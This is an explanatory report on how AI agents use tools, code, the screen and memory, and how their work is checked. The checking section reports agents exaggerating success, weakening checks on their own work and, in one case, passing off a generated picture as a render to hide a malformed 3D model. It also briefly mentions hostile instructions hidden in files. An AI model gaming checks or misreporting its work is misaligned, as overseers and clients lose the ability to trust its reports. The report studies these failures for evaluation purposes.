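```

To use the tool, the model writes `check_stock(product_id="LAMP-207")`. The harness checks the arguments against the schema and queries the stock system, which returns a stock count of zero and a delivery date of 2026-12-07.

A model chooses and calls tools using only the user's request and the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, without access to their code, according to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026). The most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A schema may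 also include a date field without specifying whether to write "2026-12-07" or "Dec 7". In Anthropic's own tests, adding a few sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

Connecting five agents to 20 services separately would take 100 connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, reduces this to 25, because each agent and each service has to support the standard only once. A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server. The harness requests a list of tools from each server and adds the lists to the prompt. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the request to the right server and returns the result.

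Before July 2026, the Model Context Protocol relied on sessions, so a server had to keep track of each connected agent. In the current version, every request contains all the information the server needs, so any of a company's machines can answer it. If a task requires information to carry over between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, a tool can return a basket number for the model to include in later calls. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building on the standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads have quadrupled since the start of the year. Automated systems make many of the downloads of such kits, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

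Tools are easy to connect, but each one takes up space in the prompt whether or not the agent uses it. In an example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools from five services fill about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. GitHub's 35 tools account for almost half of that.

A long list also makes it harder to pick the right tool. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 98.4% of the time from 10 tools, but about 88% of the time from 100. That is an old, small model, and newer ones seem less affected. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that adding unrelated tools to the relevant ones, for a total of 128, lowered accuracy by only 2.3% on average.

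One solution is to load only a search tool at first and let the model look up the others when it needs them. In an example from Anthropic with more than 50 tools, this cut the prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Opus 4.5's accuracy with large tool collections rose from 79.5% to 88.1% in the company's tests. The extra search takes time, so it isn't worthwhile for an agent with four tools. The August roadmap for the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes work on letting a server show a few tools first and reveal more as the conversation narrows.

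Tool results can take up even more space than tool descriptions. If a salesperson asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a customer record, the model receives the whole transcript from the first tool and then has to write it out again as input to the second. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens and warns that models may make mistakes when they copy so much text.

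### One program instead of many calls

A model can avoid much of this copying by writing a short program that makes the tool calls. The harness presents each tool as a function in a language such as Python and runs the program in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to anything outside it. Tool results go back to the program, and the model receives only what the program prints.

For example, a manager might ask which of 20 employees went over their travel budget last quarter. The agent has tools that list the team's members, return one person's expenses and return the budget for a job level. If each employee has 100 expenses and each expense takes 25 tokens, the data comes to 50,000 tokens.

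If the model requests the expenses one employee at a time, the harness resends all the earlier results with each new one. The model processes 2,500 tokens of expenses after the first employee, 5,000 after the second and 50,000 after the twentieth, for a total of 525,000. Requesting all 20 employees' expenses at once reduces the total to 50,000, but the model still has to add up 2,000 amounts by reading them.

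Alternatively, the model can write a script of about 300 tokens that fetches the expenses, adds them up exactly and prints the names of the people over budget. If the output takes 100 tokens, the agent uses about 400 tokens instead of 50,000.

A script can also hide a problem. Anthropic's sample script for the same example adds up every expense without checking what it was for. If someone had claimed a $1,400 laptop, the script would count it as travel, and the entry that revealed the mistake would never reach the model. Printing a few sample rows and a subtotal for each category would take little extra work and would probably expose the mistake.

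Savings in practice are smaller than in this example. On complex research tasks, Anthropic measured an average reduction from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, or 37%. Code saves few tokens when the model has to read the material anyway, for instance to judge how angry customers sound in their complaints.

Patel and colleagues compared scripts with ordinary tool calls in 14 models, using 309 tasks from a standard test of tool calling. Scripts did at least as well for 11 of the models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 82.8%. Three other OpenAI models did much worse with scripts because they wrote the characters `\n` where the code needed actual line breaks. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 started leaving out ordinary calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once, but its scripts made all 100 calls. But the tools in these tests only recorded the calls and never returned real data,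 so the results don't show how well scripts handle unexpected results.

An agent with access to a command line has even more freedom, because it can run any installed program and write new ones. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 174 tasks in a simulated software company with shared web services and 17 simulated coworkers. The table shows the results for Opus 4.8.

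| What the agent could use | Score | Tasks fully completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tools, called separately | 44.9% | 24.1% | 945,000 | $1.20 |
| Scripts limited to the same tools | 52.9% | 29.9% | 406,000 | $0.64 |
| Command line | 69.4% | 50.6% | 264,000 | $0.37 |
| Command line and the 60 tools | 67.2% | 50.0% | 569,000 | $0.55 |

With the command line, the model completed twice as many tasks as with the tools, at less than a third of the cost. Giving it both brought no further improvement. The benchmark came without a set of tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues designed the 60 themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. The command line's advantage was much smaller, about 5 to 7 points, on APEX-Agents' banking, consulting and legal tasks, where the difficulty is more often in professional judgment than in moving data.

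These results support the habits of programmers such as Simon Willison, who wrote in *Code execution with MCP* (2025) that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries did the same job better. But an agent that makes a mistake or follows hostile instructions hidden in a file can do damage in many more ways with a command line. Mak and colleagues recommend a command line where a company can isolate the agent, and scripts limited to approved tools where security rules require a fixed list of actions.

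### Skills

An agent that can run any program may not know how a particular company wants a job done. A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts and reference files. Anthropic introduced skills for its agents in October 2025. At first, the prompt contains only each skill's name and a short description. If a task matches the description, the agent opens the instructions, then reads or runs the other files as needed. A company can therefore write hundreds of pages of procedures without filling the context window.

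The accounts clerk could write a skill for matching invoices. It might include an instruction to search by amount whenever a search by supplier name finds nothing, and a script that compares the invoice and ledger totals at the end. With that instruction, the agent would have found the North Quay entry at invoice 9 instead of going back for it later.

A skill fails if its description is so vague that the agent never opens it, or if nobody updates it when the procedure changes. Its scripts also need testing. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compared, on the same tasks, agents that worked through the screen with agents that used skills on the command line. The command-line agents' results varied more because they depended on whether the skills offered the necessary operations and carried them out correctly. Repairing the skills recovered much of the command-line agents' shortfall.

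Agents can also write reusable scripts, but the benefit is less clear. When Mak and colleagues encouraged Opus 4.8 to do this in the simulated company, it created 21 scripts and reused 12 in later tasks, with no detectable gain in score. Skills are probably most valuable for recording a company's unwritten rules, because a capable model can usually rewrite a short script from scratch but cannot work out those rules that way.

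### Working through the screen

Computer use doesn't require the software to provide tools or a programming interface. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which finds the relevant button or field and returns an action, such as a click at 640 pixels across and 380 down. The harness moves the mouse and clicks, waits for the program to respond and takes another screenshot. Typing, scrolling and key presses work the same way.

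The model can misjudge where something is on the screen, particularly in professional software with rows of tiny icons. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this by asking a model to find a described item in a screenshot. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra succeeds 92.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. An agent can often recover from a missed click, because the next screenshot shows that nothing happened. Clicking the wrong button is more dangerous if the result looks plausible.

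Timing causes a different kind of error. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, a travel website shows an advertisement that keeps moving around the page. The agent locates the close button correctly, but the button has moved by the time the harness clicks. A person would easily follow it with the mouse.

Agents can also miss changes that affect the task itself. In another task, the agent is processing purchase requests when a chat message overrides one of the rules, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept following the old rules even after the new ones had appeared on the screen. A screenshot of the chat helps only if the agent goes back to look at it and reconsiders the work it has already done.

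Some models can request several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing a date and pressing Enter. This reduced Opus 4.8's average number of rounds per task from 190 to 103, and the share of tasks it completed rose slightly, from 18.5% to 20.6%. But a warning may appear after the first action and receive the keystrokes meant for the form.

### Scores and speed on OSWorld 2.0

Most tasks in the original OSWorld are short, taking a person about two minutes. By mid-2026, Opus 4.8 was scoring 83.5% on a corrected version. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file a travel expense claim using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank's website and staff details from an old report.

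The best agent in that study, Opus 4.8 with several actions per round, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks at an average cost of about $72 per task. It scored 54.8% when partial progress counted. None of the models in the study's breakdown by task length completed any task that would take a person more than about 163 minutes. Even among tasks that a person could finish within half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents. The others were often harder because they required quick reactions or a careful look at an image or video.

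In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. These scores include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra probably completed far fewer than 73% of the tasks. They also cover only the tasks that work without internet access, so comparing them directly with Opus 4.8's 54.8% is misleading.

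The times come from simulations of the delays an agent would face, but the drop from 75 minutes to 40 is large, and it came with a higher score. GPT-6 Astra may now be faster than a skilled person on many of these tasks, though the 1.6-hour figure is a median for the full set. OpenAI also sped up the Codex harness. On Mind2Web, a test of everyday tasks on websites, the new model and harness together were 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol with the old harness.

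### Agents that avoid the screen

Agents often don't use the screen even when a task calls for it. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent tools for controlling the desktop, and 34% of its public tasks specified graphical software as the main tool. Yet screen actions were a small share of what most agents did. They tried to get the same result with commands and scripts.

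Sun and colleagues connect this to a lack of professional knowledge. They classified the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. An agent that doesn't know how an engineer would use a design program tends to write a script instead, because it has had far more practice with code.

Editing files with a script can work well as a substitute for using the screen, because many programs store their documents in files that a script can edit. But in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited the file behind a spreadsheet and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. When asked for an animated transition between slides, it produced a series of finished images, which a colleague could not edit as a transition. Opus 4.7 used the screen more and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed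 one of the approvals.

GPT-6 Astra is much better at navigating a screen, so it may rely less on such substitutes. But OpenAI's scores don't show how much of the work it did by clicking.

### Choosing a method

Studies comparing the screen with the command line have had different results, probably because they used different tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) used 343 desktop tasks that agents could do either way. GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% of them through the screen, more than Claude Code did on the command line, but it took 288 seconds per task, compared with 141 for Claude Code. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 phone tasks chosen to suit commands, and every command-line agent beat every screen agent. None of the screen agents completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps, because they had to remember what they had seen in one app while looking at another.

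Separate tool calls are the most reliable choice when an agent needs only a few kinds of action and some of them have serious consequences. The lamp shop can thoroughly test its tool for booking replacements, limit it to one lamp per order and record every use. Code is better for applying an exact rule to hundreds of items or moving large amounts of data that the model doesn't need to read. Many jobs need both. For example, a script can find the 12 orders affected by a faulty part, and the agent can then make a separate call to refund each one.

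The screen is the right choice when the result has to look right, or when the agent has no other way to operate the software. Even then, an agent can do part of the work with code and use the screen to inspect the result. *CLI-Anything* (2026) argues that developers should give professional software a proper set of commands for agents and keep the screen as a fallback. That would help with programs that developers still maintain, but many companies depend on old accounting software or a supplier's website that they cannot change.

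For that kind of work, speed can decide whether an agent is worth using. Suppose the clerk's ledger runs in an old desktop program with no programming interface, and matching the invoices takes 50 searches of four screen actions each. At ten seconds per action, the agent needs about 33 minutes, while a clerk who takes 30 seconds per search would finish in 25 minutes. At five seconds per action, the agent needs only about 17 minutes and is also less likely to click on something that has moved or to be logged out.

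## Keeping track of long tasks

Matching 40 invoices uses a small part of a context window, but a full day of programming can overflow one. Suppose an agent is moving an invoicing program to a new database. It makes one tool call a minute, and each call and its result together add 2,500 tokens, because source code and test reports are much longer than ledger rows. After eight hours, the history would be 1.2 million tokens long. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1.05 million, according to *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (2026), so it would be full after seven hours.

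In the second hour, the agent notices that the monthly report is slow. It changes the program to store each customer's total instead of adding up the invoices every time. The report is now fast, but a refund test fails. The agent eventually finds that a separate program handles refunds and never updates the stored totals. It undoes the change and leaves the slow report for later.

If the few lines of history that explain the failure are gone when the agent returns to the report in the fifth hour, storing the totals will look like a good idea again.

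### Why a bigger window is not enough

Because the harness resends the history with every request, the 420 requests in seven hours would add up to about 221 million tokens. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million input tokens, that is about $2,200 before any discount for reused input. If the harness cut the history to a 20,000-token summary whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, the total would be about 46 million tokens, or $460. Companies therefore have a reason to shorten histories even when they would still fit in the model's context window.

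A model's ability to use a long history can also decline well before its context window is full. One test, MRCR v2, hides eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to repeat its answer to a particular one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, but only 73.8% on those of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3% on the same two ranges.

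The newer model has almost mastered this test, but the test question states what to look for. When the agent returns to the slow report, nobody mentions refunds, so it has to recognize on its own that a failure from three hours earlier is relevant.

Some models also change their behavior as the context window fills. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 started wrapping up work too early when it seemed to be nearing its limit, a tendency the company calls "context anxiety."

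### Trimming and compaction

The simplest way to save space is to delete old tool results by a fixed rule, such as keeping only the latest 30. For many results this does no harm, because the agent can open a file again. But after the refund test's result is deleted, the agent can see only that it ran the test, not what the test reported. Running the test again wouldn't show why it failed, because the agent has since undone the change that broke refunds and the test would now pass.

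In compaction, a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier history. Summaries tend to record the current state of the work, such as which files have changed and what is left to do. "The monthly report is still too slow" would be accurate but would not stop the agent from storing the totals again. Even "stored totals broke the refund test" might not stop it, because the agent could assume it had made a mistake the first time and try again more carefully. To prevent that, the summary has to mention the separate refund program.

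Repeated compaction makes the loss more likely. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the harness would compact the history three times between the failed fix and the fifth hour. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping the reason, the reason would have only a 73% chance of surviving all three.

Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared five ways of managing context with four models and four window sizes, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The most efficient method was to trim the context by rule first and only then have a model write a summary. Managing context helped mostly by preventing failures when the window overflowed, so it helped most with small windows. The agents could work for longer but otherwise behaved much as before.

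### Notes and searchable history

An agent can also write important findings to a file, which stays intact when the harness shortens the history. In the migration, the file might include the note "Do not store customer totals. The refund program changes balances without updating the totals." With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can request changes to its notes, and the developer decides where to store the notes.

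Notes preserve exact wording, but the agent has to predict what it will need and read them at the right time. It might not record a failed idea it doesn't plan to revisit. A comment in the report's code would be safer, because any agent that edits that code would probably see it.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a method in Codex that combines notes with a searchable history. According to a user's forum post, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a token budget limits the active context, the harness saves notes and older history, and the model can call `new_context` to start an empty window and continue from its notes. OpenAI says the model can also search earlier windows, including messages and tool outputs, for details missing from its notes. The feature was optional when Astra came out in September, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

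In the fifth hour, the agent could search for "monthly report" and find the refund failure, even if it never wrote a note about it. But if it has forgotten that it tried to speed up the report, it may not search.

In Wang's study, agents that could recover deleted material rarely did so and were no more accurate, which is a reason to doubt that searching helps much. But the study's tasks were separate, well-defined problems, most of them much shorter than a day's work. A programming agent can also often learn more by rereading the code than by searching its own history. OpenAI published scores for the model's long-context abilities but no comparison between the new method and ordinary compaction, so it is still unclear how often searching prevents a repeated mistake.

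Anthropic uses a similar design for the agents it runs for customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the harness writes every event to a log outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last recorded event.

### Handing over to a fresh session

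A developer can end a long session, rather than shorten it, and start a new one. "Each new session begins with no memory of what came before," Anthropic wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat, so the old session has to save the information the new one needs.

In Anthropic's design from November 2025, an initializer agent turns a short request, such as building a copy of Slack, into a detailed list of features. The list records whether each feature passes its tests, according to AI Engineer, which organizes conferences for AI developers. The initializer also sets up a progress file, a Git repository and a script that starts the program. A coding agent then works through the features over several sessions. In each new session, it can tell from these files what works, what comes next and how to start the program.

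For the migration, the list would correctly mark the monthly report as failing but leave out the refund program. The Git history would probably show that the agent had stored the totals and then undone the change. A careful successor might find this, especially if the commit message included the reason.

Both methods use some kind of summary, but a fresh session starts with an empty context window. The difference mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its context anxiety continued after compaction. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic stopped using fresh sessions in a later version of this harness. One continuous session with automatic compaction was enough to build a whole application. With Opus 4.6, the company also stopped dividing the work into sprints.

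A harness designed around an old model's weaknesses can therefore waste time and money with a new one. Fresh sessions use extra tokens and delay the work, and any detail missing from the handover is lost unless the next agent finds it in the code. They are still useful when a job continues the next day or a different model takes over. A team can test whether it still needs them by running a few long jobs with and without fresh sessions.

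### Recursive language models

A recursive language model handles a long input by calling itself on parts of it. The text stays outside the context window, and the model receives only a question and a way to run code on the text. It can write a program that searches the text, divides it and sends some pieces to new copies of the model. Each copy returns a short answer, and the first model combines these answers. If a piece is still too long, the copy can divide it again. Anthropic mentions the underlying idea of keeping context as an object that the model can filter or slice with code.

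Suppose the agent needs a list of every fix that failed during the day and why it failed. Its program could split the 1.2-million-token log into 24 parts of 50,000 tokens and have a copy of the model list the failures in each. If every answer is 200 tokens long, the original model reads fewer than 5,000 tokens instead of 1.2 million.

The copies still have to read the whole log, which costs about $12 each time at GPT-6 Astra's prices, compared with about 15 cents for a keyword search that returns 15,000 tokens. A cheaper model could read the parts, and the program could skip those that mention no failed tests. But a badly written program could cost much more, for example by calling the model once for every line of the log.

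The method's main weakness is connecting facts from different parts. If one copy reads about the stored totals and another reads about the refund failure, both may miss that the totals caused the failure. The first model can connect the two only if both answers include enough detail. The method therefore suits questions that divide easily, such as finding every mention of a customer, better than questions about how one event led to another. Subagents save context in a similar way, because each works in its own window.

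### Learning from one task to the next

All these methods help an agent finish one task. Whether the agent learns from that task and does the next one better is a separate question. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions. It excludes compaction and changes to the model's weights.

To measure such learning, Anthropic used a test called CL-Bench, in which an agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, the agent sees the correct one and can write notes. Every question starts a new session, so only the notes carry over. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026) reports that notes raised Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838, Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833, and Opus 5's from 0.564 to about 0.82.

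These are big improvements for models whose weights did not change. But the agents were told the correct answer every time, which rarely happens in ordinary work. An agent that writes a poor report may get no feedback, or learn only that the client was unhappy.

The models differed in what they wrote down. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 left lists of untested guesses in scattered files. Opus 5 was the first to consistently work out why an answer was wrong, test the explanation and save a rule for later questions. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before fewer than half of its answers. Telling it to read its notes first and test its guesses almost doubled its score.

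Detailed instructions could also do harm. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of notes. In the migration, an agent reading only about failed fixes would know not to store the totals, but not which fix finally sped up the report.

More notes are not necessarily better. Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and earned one badge, while Fable 5 had nine files and four badges. Sonnet 3.7 had made a file for every battle and item and spent more and more time maintaining them. Fable 5 is also a far stronger model, so its shorter notes explain only part of the difference.

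Agents can also turn lessons into procedures. Fable 5 threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and failed each time. It then changed the timing of its button presses, caught the Magikarp immediately and saved the timing change as a rule for future failures. But catching Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence for the rule. A business agent could similarly save a pointless step because an unreliable website happened to work on the second try.

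An agent can also turn a saved procedure into a skill for itself, but Opus 4.8 did not measurably benefit from its own scripts in Mak and colleagues' simulated company.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% with agents that learn from every session. This customer story from a product announcement is weaker evidence than the database test, which compared the same models with and without notes.

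### Wrong and outdated memories

A mistake saved in an agent's notes can do more harm than one it forgets, because the agent relies on those notes in later sessions. In one *Pokémon* run, Claude noted that a building it used as a landmark was east of a mountain, when it was west. Because of this error, Claude fell down the same one-way slope three times without reaching the next city. Anthropic had a model check the notes against the record of the game, and it found the error. With the corrected notes, Claude got through.

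Notes can also become outdated. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports an experiment that reversed the facts an agent had stored. An agent that only added new memories scored 0.21 afterwards, worse than the 0.31 of an agent with no memory. An agent that retired outdated memories scored 0.95. Real facts rarely all change at once, so the harm would normally be smaller, but one outdated fact can still cause an error. Bronsdon's own agent reported that a supplier's approval was still pending a week after he had approved the supplier.

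The warning about refunds could become outdated too. If a programmer later changes the refund program so that it updates the stored totals, storing them becomes a good solution, but agents that read the old note would avoid it. A better note would include the date and the file that shows the problem, so that an agent could check whether the reason still applies.

Several companies now have a model review an agent's memories between sessions, a process they call dreaming. Anthropic's version reads the existing notes and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new set without changing the original (The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*). Anthropic's memory system also records which session each memory came from and lets developers restore earlier versions.

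Dreaming can also organize information that an agent has never used. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which Opus 5 agents built a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 files belonging to a software company. Anthropic asked 25 questions about the files. A wiki built with 128 sessions of dreaming met 48% of the grading criteria on its own, ordinary search met 53%, and the two together met 61%. The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. Building the wiki takes a lot of computation upfront, so it makes sense only for files that people will ask about often.

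The benefit of a wiki depended on the kind of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which needed facts from several documents, agents with a wiki scored 87% and agents with only search scored 73%. On another legal task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. One wiki was 77% larger than the documents it was meant to organize.

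*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) argues that strong models don't need dreaming. On major memory benchmarks, agents that searched their own raw logs beat specialized memory systems, and dreaming added nothing for the strongest models. Kumar wrote the piece for the blog of Hatchery, a software vendor, and Anthropic sells dreaming, so neither company is neutral.

Their results are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because search alone also produced most of the improvement in Anthropic's software test. Keeping the full log and letting the agent search it is a sensible default, since it adds little overhead and nobody can correct a bad note without a record of what happened. Dreaming is worth adding when agents keep trusting outdated notes or have to combine facts from many documents.

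Rules that must always apply should not depend on an agent's memory. OpenAI's *Memories*, the guide to Codex's memory feature, recommends keeping these rules in project documentation or in `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for agents. The invoicing team could put the warning about refunds there, where its programmers can correct it.

### Updating the model's weights

None of these memories changes the model. Bronsdon explains that when ChatGPT remembers someone is vegetarian, software outside the model has saved that fact and adds it to new conversations.

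Developers do change the weights between releases, as Cognition did when it trained Kimi K3 further to make SWE-2. This can improve a skill across many tasks without using space in the prompt. But reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and the lesson about refunds comes from a single failure. The invoicing team can also read a note and delete it if it is wrong, but it has no easy way to remove one lesson from a model's weights. If a provider trained one company's exceptions into a model that all its customers share, other companies' agents could start following them too.

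A company could train its own copy of a model, but it would have to repeat the work whenever it switched to a newer one. Retraining makes more sense for a skill that an agent uses thousands of times a day and that a program can score. Facts about one customer or one codebase change too often for retraining, so they belong in files.

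## Checking the work

Someone has to check an agent's finished work, and the effort that takes often decides whether delegating the job was worthwhile.

### When delegation pays

Suppose a job costs h when a person does it. An agent costs a per attempt, checking its work costs v, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and a person then redoes the job from scratch, delegating costs on average:

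a + v + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h, the cost of doing the job by hand, when:

p > (a + v) / h

For example, if a market summary takes $400 of an analyst's time, running the agent costs $20 and checking its work costs $80, delegating saves money on average when the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the average cost is $300 per summary, a saving of $100. At 15.8%, Fable 5's success rate on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the average cost is about $437, so it would be cheaper to leave the job to the analyst.

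A cheaper agent changes little here, because most of the $100 pays for checking. If the agent's price fell from $20 to $2, the required success rate would fall only from 25% to 20.5%. Halving the cost of checking would lower it to 15%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification requires scarce experts and time for results to come in. The paper suggests that chatbots and image generators caught on early because almost anyone can judge a reply or a picture at a glance.

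The formula assumes a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check catches 80% of failures, and each one it misses eventually costs the company $2,000 because somebody acts on a wrong figure. The average cost becomes:

$100 + (1 − p) × (0.8 × $400 + 0.2 × $2,000) = $100 + (1 − p) × $720

The agent now has to succeed more than 58% of the time. At a 50% success rate, delegating loses $60 per summary instead of saving $100.

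A manager could easily overlook this loss, because an undetected failure looks like a success and nobody spends $400 redoing it. If the manager counts only the department's own spending, delegation seems to save money at any success rate above about 6%.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar cost formula to study this conflict of interest. In its mathematical model, a worker decides whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result, while the employer bears part of the loss from mistakes. The worker's best choice can change abruptly with skill at spotting errors, so of two workers with nearly equal skill, one may check carefully and the other not at all. A better AI can leave the employer worse off if it leads workers to stop checking.

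The market summaries show similar jumps even without a conflict of interest. Doing the work by hand is cheapest if the agent succeeds less than 58% of the time. Between 58% and about 94%, it is cheapest to delegate the work and check it. Above that, the check costs more than it saves. These thresholds depend heavily on the $2,000 figure, which a company usually has to guess.

### Six kinds of check

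| Check | Cost of each use | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Very low, once someone has written them | Accepting faults that no test covers |
| Formal proof | Computer time, plus a person's time to read the statement | Proving a different statement from the intended one |
| The agent's own review | Some extra tokens | Repeating the misunderstanding that caused the error |
| Independent critic | Another agent's work, often several rounds of it | Approving files it can't inspect properly |
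| Model as judge | Usually much less than an expert | Accepting too much work that looks good |
| Human expert | Usually the highest | Disagreeing with other experts on borderline work |

Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. When METR had maintainers review AI-written patches, it included 31 that had failed the automatic grader, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues, but would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed. A pass was therefore much less reliable than a fail, at least in the three projects involved.

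Holding some tests back is one way to find out how much the others miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. Hidden tests then combine those features, as a real user would. For the invoicing program, the visible tests might check discounts and refunds separately, while a hidden test refunds a discounted order. An agent that wrote code just to pass the visible tests would probably fail the hidden one. An honest mistake could also cause that failure, so a gap between the visible and hidden test scores doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

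A formal proof rules out faulty steps, but as the Lean examples showed, a person still has to check that it proves the right statement.

Asking an agent to review its own work can catch simple slips, such as a missing file. It is a poor final check because, according to the Center for AI Safety, worker agents tend to be too optimistic about their output and rarely examine it critically. One likely reason is that the agent reviews the work with the same history that produced it. If it misread the brief in the first hour, the finished work will match the misreading. The history also contains the agent's arguments for its choices and few arguments against them.

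Training may add to the problem, because a model can earn a reward for falsely claiming to have finished a job if the claim convinces the grader. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study in which the research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions. Agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

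Even human experts don't always agree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. But they rated about 85% of the whole set as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. A second opinion is therefore most useful when one expert has narrowly accepted or rejected the work.

### The worker-critic loop

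For the July round of RLI tests, the Center for AI Safety paired each worker agent with an independent critic. The worker received the client's brief and files and produced a deliverable. The critic then reviewed it as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. If the critic found faults, the worker revised the deliverable and resubmitted it, until the critic accepted it or the project's budget ran out.

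In the advertisement for the tree-care company, for example, a critic might notice that the narrator has moved on to safety while the screen still shows a consultation with a customer. The worker could then move the scene change and export the video again. A critic is more likely than the worker to notice a fault like this because it hasn't spent hours making the video and its only job is to find problems.

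The Center for AI Safety found that the loop improved results and let agents do better work with a larger budget. Without a critic, nothing prompts a worker to use the rest of its budget once it concludes that it has finished. But the center published no comparison of the same models with and without a critic, so outsiders can't tell how much of July's improvement came from the loop.

The critic also missed many flaws. The center chose budgets large enough for most projects to finish within them, so the critic presumably accepted most of the deliverables. Human evaluators still rejected 84% of Fable 5's work and more than 90% of the work by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. A company should therefore use a critic to raise the agent's success rate but still pay for a final check.

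### The render that hid a bad model

GPT-5.5's 3D model of the bathroom was malformed, but the fault was easy to miss because its picture of the room came from an image generator instead. The client had asked for a render, which is an image that software calculates from a 3D model, so a convincing picture would normally be good evidence that the 3D model was sound.

A reviewer had to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes, because looking more carefully at the picture would have been little help. A harness could automate part of this check by rendering the submitted model and comparing the result with the agent's picture. That would cost little per project, but only a developer who had foreseen this kind of substitution would think to add it.

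### An automated judge that was too generous

Human evaluation of RLI is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with a model. The judge, an agent, opened the AI system's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI system's. The center tuned the judge on four older systems (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max). Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the systems' work overall, so the center set the judge's threshold to accept about the same share.

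With the same threshold, the judge then graded two newer models that had played no part in the tuning.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge passed, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 deliverables it passed, so a company that relied on the judge to decide what to send to clients would have sent mostly bad work. These percentages are minimums because they assume the judge passed every deliverable that people had accepted.

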